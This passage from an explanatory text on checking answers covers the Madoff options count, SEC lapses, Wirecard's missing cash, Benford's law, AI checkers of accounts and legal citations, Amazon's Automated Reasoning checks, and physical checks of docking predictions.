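3. Sell *call options* on the index. A call gives its buyer the right to buy at a fixed price, so selling calls brings in money but gives up gains above that price.

Harry Markopolos, an options specialist, examined the strategy because his employer wanted to offer something similar. He told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading a one-page marketing document (Markopolos, 2009, *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*). He then looked up how many options on the index existed, using exchange figures printed in the *Wall Street Journal*, which took him less than 30 minutes.

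He first took his analysis to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American financial markets, in May 2000. The version he sent in March 2001, which the SEC later released as *Requested Files* (2001), sets out the arithmetic. On 2 May 2000 there were 122,731 put contracts and 102,745 call contracts outstanding on the index. Each contract covered 100 times the index level of 776.75, or $77,675, so the puts could protect about $9.5 billion of shares and the calls covered just under $8 billion. According to the marketing document, Madoff bought puts covering the full value of his shares and sold calls covering the same amount.

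Markopolos estimated that the strategy held between $3 billion and $7 billion. At $3 billion, Madoff would have needed 31% of all the puts and 38% of all the calls. At $7 billion, he would have needed 73% and 88%. These shares are implausibly large but below 100%, so they don't by themselves show that the strategy was impossible.

Markopolos therefore added two arguments. The first was that Madoff's reported returns hardly moved with the market, so his options would have had to offset nearly every movement in his shares. Options of the kind he described change in value less than half as much as the index, so he would have needed more of them than existed. The second was that other traders would have noticed, and exploited, anyone who held a third of the market. Both arguments were sound, but a reader needed to understand options trading to follow them.

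As the fund grew, comparing its size with the supply of options became decisive. At a hearing published as *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2009), Markopolos put the fund's size at $12–20 billion in October 2001 and $30 billion in November 2005. The supply of options did not keep up. Shortly after Madoff's arrest in December 2008, *Madoff Strategy Dwarfed S&P 100 Options in Trades 'Never Done'* (Kearns, 2008) reported that all the outstanding options on the S&P 100 could protect only $3.25 billion of shares. Madoff's strategy would have required at least ten times as many options.

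The published total covers only options traded on exchanges, so Madoff could still have made private contracts with banks. Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, notes that Markopolos had anticipated this possibility in his 2005 submission. Banks limit how much they will risk on a single trading partner, and private contracts on this scale would have exceeded those limits. Markopolos asked the SEC to check by contacting the banks' trading staff directly.

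An investor could also check individual trades. In an email to the SEC, *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, Markopolos passed on a second-hand account of a fund manager who asked Madoff for records of his options trades. The manager compared them with the public feed that lists the time and price of every exchange trade. None of the trades matched, and he withdrew his money.

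Madoff's returns were suspicious in themselves. He reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500, an index of American shares, fell in 26 of them. In August 1998 the index lost 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns* (Bernard and Boyle, 2009) simulated a similar strategy with market data from 1990 to 2008. The strategy's annual returns had a standard deviation of 10.72%, compared with 2.45% for a fund that invested through Madoff. In the first simulation, the strategy earned roughly as much as Madoff reported, but with realistic option prices it earned about five percentage points a year less.

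Bernard and Boyle call the reported results theoretically impossible, but their limits depend on a standard model of how share prices move. They also cite a calculation in which a manager with extraordinary skill at picking shares, adding at least 8.5% a year, could have produced similar returns. Nobody is known to have such skill, so the returns were very strong evidence that the account was false, but not proof. The options count was harder to explain because even a skilled trader can't hold contracts that don't exist.

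The count could refute Madoff's explanation of his returns without showing where they came from. In 2001 Markopolos thought the returns might be real, but if so, they were not earned "with index option based strategies". His alternative explanations were a Ponzi scheme and *front-running*, in which a broker illegally trades ahead of its customers' orders. He ruled out front-running only later, when the fund had become so large that the brokerage's customers would have noticed it.

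### Why the SEC did not act

The SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, investigated this failure after Madoff confessed. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) reports six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, which led to two investigations and three examinations. According to the experts Kotz hired, the most important step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. On five occasions, SEC staff came close to doing this.

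| Period | Independent source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The Depository Trust Company, which keeps records of shareholdings | Obtained its records from Madoff instead |
| 2004–05 | NASD, an organisation that oversaw brokers | Drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2004–05 | The institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity, but did not follow up |
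| From 2006 | NASD | Learned that he held no options on a certain date, but did not follow up |
| From 2006 | Madoff's supposed trading partners in Europe | Drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

The examiners thought the data would take too long to review, so they didn't send the first request. Kotz concludes that any of these efforts would very probably have exposed the fraud if properly completed. The two requests from 2006 would have worked especially well together, because Madoff could have explained the absence of exchange-traded options by pointing to private contracts in Europe, and the unsent letter would have tested that explanation.

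Instead, the staff mostly questioned Madoff himself. They caught him in contradictions and then accepted his answers, even implausible ones. The teams had little relevant experience, and the examinations of 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running. The later investigation dealt mainly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. The law firm Cooley, in *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, adds that the staff doubted the complaints because Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, didn't fit their picture of a Ponzi schemer.

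The SEC had to choose among tens of thousands of complaints, according to Representative Scott Garrett at the House hearing. That volume is a reason to start with the complaints that staff can test quickly against published figures. The options count, for example, took half an hour.

The failed examinations also did harm, because when potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm and found no fraud. An examination that never confirms a trade has a miss rate q close to 100% for Ponzi schemes, so passing it should not have reassured anyone.

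### Cash that no bank held

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, had books that balanced for years. In 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Its accounts included €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its total assets, which a trustee supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia. The false cash had a matching entry on the other side of the balance sheet, so the accounts still added up.

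Wirecard's auditor, the accounting firm EY, had approved the accounts for about a decade. EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard to verify the money in Asia. In June 2020, when auditors tried to confirm the money with the two Philippine banks that supposedly held it, the banks replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably didn't exist and filed for insolvency the same month.

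A bank confirmation is simple, but it works only if the auditor contacts the bank independently. If the reply passes through the company or its trustee, a fraudster can forge it, and q rises towards 100%. The SEC had made the same mistake in 1992, when it obtained the depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository. Even a genuine confirmation can show only that an account holds €1.9 billion, not that the company has disclosed all its debts to other banks.

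### What first digits can reveal

Investigators can't check every invoice with an outside party, so they often look for unusual patterns first. One of the best-known methods uses *Benford's law*, which the astronomer Simon Newcomb described in 1881 and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered in 1938. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 4.6% with 9.

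Steady growth shows why this happens. If a firm's sales grow by 10% a year, they take a little over seven years to go from €1,000 to €2,000, but just over one year to go from €9,000 to €10,000. The sales figure therefore starts with 1 for about 30% of the time it takes to grow from €1,000 to €10,000. More generally, the law holds when the logarithms of the numbers are spread smoothly over a wide range. People who make up numbers often spread the first digits too evenly or favour amounts just below a limit.

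For example, suppose a manager can approve invoices below €5,000 alone. The firm has 1,000 genuine invoices whose amounts follow Benford's law, so about 97 of the amounts start with 4. If the manager adds 40 false invoices for between €4,900 and €4,999, about 137 of the 1,040 amounts will start with 4, compared with the 101 that the law predicts. The excess is nearly four times the usual random variation, so an investigator would have good reason to look at those invoices. If the manager added only five false invoices, the excess would be too small to stand out.

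But the same excess could come from sales of a machine that the firm prices at €4,500, so a violation of Benford's law is only a soft indicator of false accounts. The law assumes that the amounts cover several powers of ten and that no fixed price, minimum or maximum dominates them. Many honest accounts break these assumptions. With enough data, a statistical test will also detect deviations that are real but too small to matter.

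Following Benford's law is also weak evidence of honesty. If a set of invoices follows the law exactly, so does the same set with every amount inflated by 20%, because multiplying by a constant only shifts the logarithms. Someone who knows the law can generate amounts that fit it with a spreadsheet, by raising 10 to random powers between 2 and 5.

Auditors have similar difficulties with other rules for picking out suspicious entries in a firm's books. *AuditCopilot*, a paper on using language models to find such entries, reports that rule-based tests produce overwhelming numbers of false alarms and do poorly on subtle irregularities. The language models did better on both artificial and real books, but they also relied on soft indicators.

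### How frauds come to light

Known frauds within organisations most often come to light because someone reports them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) studies occupational fraud, in which people defraud the organisation they work for. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips led to the detection of 43% of these cases, according to *2026 ACFE Fraud Report Insights* (2026), a summary by the accounting firm Brady Ware. Brady Ware attributes all these tips to employees. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also accounted for 43% of detections, but only 52% of the tips came from employees, while 21% came from customers and 11% from vendors. Tips uncovered more than three times as many of the 2024 report's cases as the next most common method.

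A tip can reveal what the books omit, such as the fact that nobody has ever dealt with a particular supplier. But these figures don't show that tips are better than other checks at catching any particular fraud. They include only frauds that were eventually found, and they attribute each one only to the method that first detected it. Bank confirmations might catch nearly every case of invented cash and still account for a small share of the total. Madoff's case shows that a tip is of little use if nobody tests it.

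### Can AI models apply the identities?

The identities miss coordinated fraud, but they can still catch honest errors. Investors increasingly use AI models to read company accounts, and *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tests whether the models can tell consistent accounts from inconsistent ones. The benchmark uses annual reports that 43 large American companies filed with the SEC. Panda changed one figure at a time by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes broke a sum within a statement, while others created a mismatch between two statements or two years.

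The main comparison used 43 unaltered sets of accounts and 62 with an error. Each model received a list of relationships to check and an instruction to ignore small rounding differences. Fourteen models completed the test, and nine of them flagged 95–100% of the unaltered accounts as wrong. The table shows some of their results, along with those of a simple program that checked 15 fixed relationships.

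| Checker | Errors missed (q) | Unaltered accounts flagged (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 48% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and five others | 0 | 100% |

The last seven models caught every error only because they flagged everything. An overseer who looked only at the share of errors caught would have rated them as highly as Claude Sonnet 4. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, but progress alone may not solve this problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and did far worse.

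Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had correctly calculated a real difference but wrongly treated it as an error. For example, Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory added up to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets were $35.0 billion. GPT-4.1 reported an error, but the other $16.8 billion consisted of items such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified accounts in the test left out. The rule that parts must add up to the total is a hard constraint only if the list of parts is complete. Panda acknowledges that the list of checks in the prompt may have encouraged the mistake, because it presented some incomplete sums as if they had to balance.

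The rule-based program avoided false alarms by checking only relationships that held exactly in the unaltered accounts, so its r of zero is less impressive than it looks. Panda had also excluded companies with inconsistent data and used accounting identities to fill in some missing figures. If a company didn't report total liabilities, for instance, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, which guaranteed that the balance sheet would balance.

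On the full collection of 1,942 altered accounts, the program caught 53% of the errors. It found every mismatch between statements but only 31% of the errors in sums and 14% of the errors between years. With a very tight tolerance, the size of an error made almost no difference. The program caught even tiny changes to figures that appeared in its 15 relationships but missed 20% changes to other figures. When Panda extended the program to 30 relationships, it caught every error but also flagged every unaltered set of accounts. One of the added rules treated spending on buildings and equipment as the only investment, although companies also buy other firms and sell assets.

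Large companies usually report whole millions, but the altered figures could have decimals. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes flagged such a figure because the decimals looked out of place. When Panda rounded the altered figures to match the rest of each statement, the share of errors the model caught fell from 100% to 79%. The model still flagged none of the unaltered accounts. The 79% figure is the better guide to real accounts, where errors don't introduce stray decimals.

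Allowing for rounding also raises q. When the rule-based program ignored differences of up to 1%, it caught 39% of the errors in the full collection instead of 53%. With a 5% tolerance, it caught 22%.

Even Claude Sonnet 4 could raise many false alarms in practice. It raised none on the 43 unaltered accounts, but with so few accounts, that result is compatible with a true r of up to about 8%. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 real filings contain an error like those in the test. At q = 21% and r = 8%, the model would flag about 16 of them along with 78 correct filings, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. Panda has written a new prompt that tells models not to assume that the visible items make up the whole total, but has not yet used it to compare the models.

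## Can a legal answer be shown to be impossible?

Some legal answers are easy to refute. If a brief (a written argument to a court) relies on a decision that no court ever issued, that part of the brief is wrong, whatever the law on the subject is. But many legal rules have exceptions, and lawyers can disagree about what a rule means, so an answer that seems to break a rule may still be correct.

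### From facts to interpretation

The conditions in this table run roughly from the most factual to the most open to interpretation. The first four examples are American.

| Condition | Apparent violation | Why the answer could still be right |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case exists | A search finds no case with the cited name and number | The database is incomplete, or the lawyer mistyped the number |
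| The court has power to hear the matter | A Texan sues an Ohioan in federal court for $50,000, although such disputes between citizens of different states must involve more than $75,000 | The claim is based on a federal law, so the minimum doesn't apply |
| The statute was in force | A worker who sued over her pay in 2008 relies on a law signed in January 2009 | Congress made that law, the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, effective from May 2007 |
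| The deadline has not passed | Someone sues over a broken contract after six years and five months, although the limit is six years | The state paused the limitation period |
| The conduct falls under the rule | A cyclist rides through a park that bans vehicles | A judge may decide that a bicycle is not a vehicle |

The limit on a US federal court's power is unusually firm, because the court must dismiss a case it has no power to hear, even if both sides want to continue. By contrast, a court will usually hear a late claim if the defendant doesn't object to the delay.

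Deadlines also have exceptions that depend on facts outside the claim. New York normally allows six years to sue over a broken contract, so a claim filed on 1 February 2022 over a breach on 1 September 2015 would normally be five months late. But the governor's COVID-19 orders paused the time limit from 20 March to 3 November 2020, which extended the deadline by about seven and a half months, to the middle of April 2022.

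The rule that claims fail after six years is therefore only a soft indicator. It becomes a hard constraint when "unless an exception applies" is added. To use the full rule, an overseer needs a complete list of the exceptions and the facts that show whether any of them applies. Relying on an incomplete list would be similar to GPT-4.1's mistake with Cisco's accounts, when it treated a partial list of assets as complete.

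When the dispute is about meaning, as with the bicycle, rejecting an answer means predicting what a judge would decide. Some decisions, such as whether to grant bail, leave so much to the judge that an overseer can rarely show a single answer to be wrong. Comparing several answers may help. In one experiment, adding crimes led a model to grant bail it had previously denied.

### Checking whether a case exists

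American citations contain enough detail for a quick check. For example, "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" refers to a decision that a federal appeals court issued in 1993. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports, and the relevant passage is on page 767. An overseer can look up the volume and page and see whether the case there has the name given in the citation. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at a page where a different case, Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co., begins.

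Language models often invent citations, and lawyers and people representing themselves have filed them in court. Liu and colleagues gathered more than 1,000 such filings, partly from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the database listed 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The database mainly covers matters in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

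False citations have become less common since the early models, but the decline hasn't been steady. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early versions were false, compared with 1.2% from a version released in mid-2024 and 6.6% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These figures count only cases that don't exist or whose names don't match. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which take longer to check.

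To test whether AI can do the checking, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from briefs written before 2022 and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 model-written summaries of court decisions, most of which were wrong. They had AI agents look for the errors in a test set of 390 items. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions. The table shows results for the agent that caught the most errors, which used GPT-5.

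| Error | Example | Caught | Missed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A citation to a series of law reports that doesn't exist | 100% | 0 |
| Wrong name | "Boone v. Vinson" at the page where Cinel v. Connick begins | 100% | 0 |
| Wrong page reference | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Misquotation | "resides within" instead of "falls within" | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Misstated holding (what the court decided) | The wrong law given as the basis of a ruling | 83.2% | 16.8% |

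The first result is less impressive than it looks, because a convincing fake would also cite a real series of law reports. The second is better evidence, because attaching an invented name to a real volume and page produces the same kind of mismatch. The poor result for page references is partly due to missing data, which would also hinder a stronger model. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which are often available only from the paid services Westlaw and LexisNexis.

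The GPT-5 agent also raised many false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained an error, and that share would be lower in ordinary briefs, which have fewer errors. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the newer Opus 4.8 model, was right about 76% of the passages it flagged but caught only 63% of the errors.

Some false alarms arose because the agents treated CourtListener as complete. Of the 27,949 different citations in the original briefs, 2,854 (about 10%) were not in the database. Suppose a brief cites 100 cases and two are invented. An overseer who rejects every citation that CourtListener lacks will reject both, along with about ten real ones. The test set contained 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, the GPT-5 agent flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

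The better agents looked for other evidence before rejecting a citation. For example, when the GPT-5 agent couldn't find Walters v. Benedict College in CourtListener, it found a federal court document that cited the case. This method can make an invented case look real, because a judge who exposes the invention may name the case in an opinion, where a later search can find it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases now represent such cases.

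A complete public database would make the check much more reliable. Canada's free public database, CanLII, is generally complete for decisions since 2001, so a Canadian tribunal could reasonably expect people to use "a simple search on CanLII" to confirm that a case exists.

Even a sound rejection doesn't show that anyone used AI or invented anything. The agents also found more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 instead of volume 276. A citation with the wrong volume number fails the check, but the case and the argument may both be good.

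### A correction that left the errors in place

In January 2026 a lawyer in Leiske v. Kidd, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, filed a brief he had revised with an AI tool. His opponents pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law, and the next day he filed a corrected version. In a letter of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the judge found that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

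One passage of the brief cited a real case, Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., for the principle that people who manage a company nearly always have a personal financial stake in line with the company's. According to Will, that principle does not appear in Perconti, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

This citation passes an existence check because the case is real. A false quotation is easy to refute, since a text search will show that the exact words aren't in the decision. Without the quotation marks, the same sentence becomes a paraphrase, and someone has to read the decision to reject it. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements, which made them harder to catch.

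The lawyer's clients had nevertheless won that stage of the dispute in February, when the court ruled in their favour on the issue the brief addressed. As with Deolalikar's failed proof, rejecting the argument didn't show that its conclusion was false.

In November the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court spared the firm because it had trained its staff and required an experienced lawyer to review AI output.

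Errors like the one about Perconti are common. In 42% of the matters in Charlotin's database (933 of 2,203), someone cited a real authority for a claim it doesn't support. The true share may be higher, because such errors are harder to notice than invented cases. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing should vouch for its quotations and descriptions of holdings as well as its citations.

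### Does the case support the claim?

Misdescriptions like this one are especially hard for AI checkers to catch because nothing in the decision contradicts them. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave seven models the full text of decisions by New York's highest court and short claims about them. The models had to decide whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. On average, they accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address.

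One sentence can be enough to refute a claim that a decision contradicts, but showing that the decision never makes a point requires reading all of it. The models also drew on outside knowledge. In one decision, a defendant had violated a numbered section of New York's traffic law. The claim described the offence in plain English as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. Most models accepted this correct description, but the test counted their acceptance as an error because the decision never used those words. The miss rate therefore depends partly on how strictly the specification defines support.

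The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.5% of all the unsupported claims, but it had helped build the test. Demir and Canbaz suggest that combining models, for instance by majority vote, could reduce such errors. But a simple majority of these seven would not have beaten the best model, because at least four models were wrong on 4.7% of the claims, while Gemini 3 Flash was wrong on about 3%.

Models also tend to choose an authority when none of the options is right. Demir used 5,314 passages in which a court cites a case, and asked models to pick the case's holding from a list that always included "none of these". In 1,670 of the passages, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Six language models still picked a wrong holding in 38–86% of these altered items. Most of the models were small and cheap and ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models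 might do better.

Demir also tested four models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. They made this mistake in 30–61% of the items. Jev, the most cautious of them, had the lowest rate, but it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items where the correct holding was present, compared with less than 8% for each of the six language models. When the best language model's answer was accepted only if a probability-returning model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half.

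### Turning rules into logic

Some organisations have rules precise enough for a computer to test an answer against them. Amazon sells a service for this purpose called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates a written policy into logical rules, such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 75% of the base fee". People can then inspect and correct the rules.
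2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into assumed facts and a conclusion.
3. The service compares the translations. By default it continues only if all three agree.
4. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, tests the facts and the conclusion against the rules.

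The solver can reach four verdicts. The examples use a park where people over 65 count as seniors and qualify for a discount.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | The assumed facts contradict the rules | "You are 70 and not a senior, so you pay full price" |
| Invalid | The facts are possible, but the conclusion contradicts them and the rules | "You are 70, so you don't qualify for a discount" |
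| Valid | The conclusion must be true if the facts are | "You are 70, so you qualify for a discount" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | "You are visiting in low season, so you qualify for a discount" |

The service returns other verdicts if the translations disagree, if it can't express the answer in the policy's terms, or if the text is too long.

An answer can be satisfiable even if most people would call it wrong. In An and colleagues' example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit the park in low season, and a chatbot says that she can't afford it. The low-season fee is $37.50. A 40% discount reduces it to $22.50, a $10 processing fee raises it to $32.50, and a 10% tax brings it to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than she has.

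However, the park also sells credits at 60 cents each, and each credit pays for $1 of admission. Using them reduces the discount to 25%, so the fee before tax becomes $38.13. If she buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash, she spends $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, so she can get in. The verdict is "satisfiable" because the rules don't determine whether she buys credits. Two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, wrongly judged the chatbot's answer valid.

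An and colleagues report a "soundness" of over 99%, which is the share of all decisions in which the service didn't call a wrong answer valid. They tested it on 563 questions and answers, three times each, and it called a wrong answer valid in 10 of the 1,689 decisions, or 0.6%, so they put soundness at 99.4%. This isn't the share of wrong answers that the service stops. A service that approved everything would also score 99% if only one answer in 100 was wrong, and one that approved nothing would score 100%.

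Only 558 of the decisions involved wrong answers, so the miss rate q is 10/558, or 1.8%. The other 1,131 involved correct answers, and the service failed to confirm 962 of them. If only "valid" counts as a pass, r is 962/1,131, or 85%. The table compares the service with other methods on the same questions.

| Method | Wrong answers approved (q) | Correct answers not confirmed (r) |
|---|---|---|
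| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 1.8% | 85% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 72% |
| AI judge, three votes that must all agree | 5.4% | 68% |
| AI judge with extended reasoning, one vote | 8.8% | 45% |

About 67% of the answers in the test were correct, compared with 94% of those the service called valid and 64% of the rest. A "valid" verdict is therefore strong evidence that an answer is correct, while the lack of one barely lowers the chance that it's correct. Casting out nines works the opposite way, because it only looks for a violation, whereas the service tries to prove the answer from the rules. The 64% figure combines the verdicts meant to refute an answer, "invalid" and "impossible", with "satisfiable" and failed translations, so it doesn't measure how often a refutation is mistaken.

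Chatbots can use the verdicts to revise their answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the service marked valid from 9% to 46%. This is weak evidence that the answers improved, because the same service produced both the verdicts used for revision and the final results.

Most of the paper's authors work for Amazon, which sells the service. Their modified set of questions isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the main test. The researchers also produced many of the wrong answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition from a correct one, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make different mistakes.

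The solver's logic is reliable, but the translation into logic is the weak step. Requiring three translations to agree, instead of using just one, cut q from 4.8% to 1.8%, which suggests that mistranslations caused many of the wrong approvals. The solver still can't detect a mistake that all three translations share, or a mistake in the rules.

Exceptions cause some of these mistakes. One airline's refund policy starts with the rule that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated can't get a refund, but a later section makes exceptions, including for passengers whom the airline refused to let board. A chatbot correctly told such a passenger that he could get a refund, and the service returned "impossible". The language model had translated the general rule and the exception as two separate rules, without making one an exception to the other. One therefore forbade the refund and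 the other required it, which meant that no passenger could be in this situation. An and colleagues found that "impossible" verdicts on this policy consistently indicated faults in the rules, so an overseer who sees one should check the rules before rejecting the answer.

Correcting the rules took several hours. On 62 test answers about the airline's policy, it reduced the number of wrong answers approved from 2 out of 18 to none, and the share of correct answers not confirmed from 75% to 55%. (The paper gives the miss rate before the corrections as 8.7%, but 2 out of 18 is 11%, and no whole number out of 18 gives 8.7%.) With only 18 wrong answers, zero approvals is compatible with a true q of up to about 15%. The people correcting the rules also had access to about two thirds of the tests and may have fitted the rules to them.

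Some problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight can claim one. A solver can test an answer against either reading, but the airline has to decide which one it meant.

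## Do physical checks catch errors in AI-generated science?

Physical constraints leave less room for interpretation than written rules such as an airline's refund policy. For example, two atoms can't occupy the same space, and a program can check any structure an AI model proposes for overlapping atoms.

### Molecules that could not exist

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Finding out exactly how a drug sits there takes slow laboratory work, usually with crystals and X-rays, so chemists also use programs that predict it. Researchers usually judge a prediction by the average distance (the root mean square) between its atoms and their positions in the crystal. By convention, a prediction counts as correct if this average is below 2 ångströms, or two ten-billionths of a metre. But neighbouring carbon atoms are only about 1.5 ångströms apart, so a prediction can meet this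 standard even if some of its atoms overlap.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced a program of the same name that looks for such impossibilities. It has three groups of tests:

- **Identity.** The predicted molecule must have the same atoms, bonds and handedness as the drug the user asked about. (Like gloves, many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions.)
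- **Shape.** Bond lengths and angles may be at most 25% outside their normal range. Certain rings of atoms must be flat to within 0.25 ångströms, and the molecule's energy may be at most 100 times the average for 50 ordinary shapes of the same molecule.
- **Clashes.** Atoms of the drug and the protein may not come closer than 75% of the sum of their radii, and at most 7.5% of the drug's volume may overlap with the protein.

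The identity tests are hard constraints, but the other tests depend on chosen limits. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose loose limits that nearly all real crystal structures meet, which keeps r close to zero but raises q. Lowering the energy limit from 100 to 7 would reject about 5% of real structures.

The table shows results for 85 well-known drug–protein pairs, many of which were in the AI methods' training data. Gold and AutoDock Vina are conventional programs.

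| Method | Within 2 ångströms | Within 2 ångströms and physically valid |
|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (AI) | 72% | 47% |
| TankBind (AI) | 59% | 6% |
| Uni-Mol (AI) | 45% | 12% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |

The AI method DiffDock looked better than the conventional programs when predictions were judged only by their distance from the drug's true position. TankBind, another AI method, put 50 of the 85 drugs in roughly the right place, but only 5 of those predictions were physically possible. The others often had the wrong handedness. On 308 newer drug-protein pairs that none of the AI methods had trained on, DiffDock did best among the AI methods with 12% correct, while the conventional programs Gold and AutoDock Vina reached 55% and 58%.

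A failed test didn't always mean that the drug was in the wrong place. Buttenschoen and colleagues could repair many AI predictions by using standard physics software to shift the atoms and lower the energy. In one Uni-Mol prediction, this shortened an overlong bond, flattened the rings and reduced the error in position from 2.0 to 1.1 ångströms. The same procedure can also correct the shape of a molecule that is in entirely the wrong place.

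### Valid molecules in the wrong place

Most predictions from newer models pass physical checks. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), 89% of predictions from Boltz-1x and 90–92% from a new method passed PoseBusters, a set of such checks, when counting the best of five predictions. Some developers now build the physics into the prediction process, as in *Pyrite* (2026), whose model steers its predictions towards valid structures while generating them.

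This makes the molecules more realistic, but it also makes passing a physical check weaker evidence that the prediction is correct. A well-formed drug molecule can sit backwards in its binding pocket without breaking any law of physics.

Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, studied seven recent models, including AlphaFold 3. Each model made 25 predictions for every drug–protein pair. About 60% of the models' top-ranked predictions were correct before any check for physical validity. They don't report what share of the valid predictions were wrong, but their other results suggest roughly 35–40%. Only 6.2% of the sets of 25 contained no valid prediction, so removing those sets can't change the share of wrong predictions much. In about three quarters of the sets, the predictions were either all correct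 or all wrong, so picking a different valid prediction from one of those sets wouldn't have changed whether the user's choice was correct.

Passing PoseBusters therefore raises confidence in these models' predictions only slightly above the original 60%. The check can also reject predictions that put the drug in the right place. In about 5% of cases where all 25 predictions did so, none was physically valid.

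Finer physical calculations don't help much either. *Pyrite* reports that an energy score barely beat chance at ranking the predictions of three public models. The level of agreement among a model's 25 predictions was a much better guide. Broster and colleagues found that 96.1% of the valid top-ranked predictions were correct in the tenth of cases with the most agreement, compared with 5.8% in the tenth with the least. Agreement still doesn't guarantee that a prediction is correct, since a model can make the same mistake 25 times.

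The number of tests passed can also overstate how thoroughly a prediction was checked. *Blending experimental electron density information to protein-ligand interaction* (2026) uses a version of PoseBusters with 22 tests. Two only confirm that the files load. Six check for clashes with water or cofactors (metal ions and other helpers that many proteins need), but the researchers had left both out of the structures. Only 14 tests could therefore reject a prediction on physical grounds, and a drug placed where a cofactor belongs could pass all 22.

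### Why a simulation can be right about the wrong problem

Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature along a metal rod one metre long. The rod produces heat evenly throughout, and both ends stay at 0 °C. For a certain rate of heating, the temperature x metres from one end is 400x(1 − x) °C, which peaks at 100 °C in the middle.

If the input file leaves out the condition at the far end, many simulation programs treat that end as insulated. The temperature then becomes 800x − 400x², and the far end reaches 400 °C. Both solutions obey the same law of heat conduction, and in both the heat leaving the rod equals the heat it produces, so either would pass an energy conservation check.

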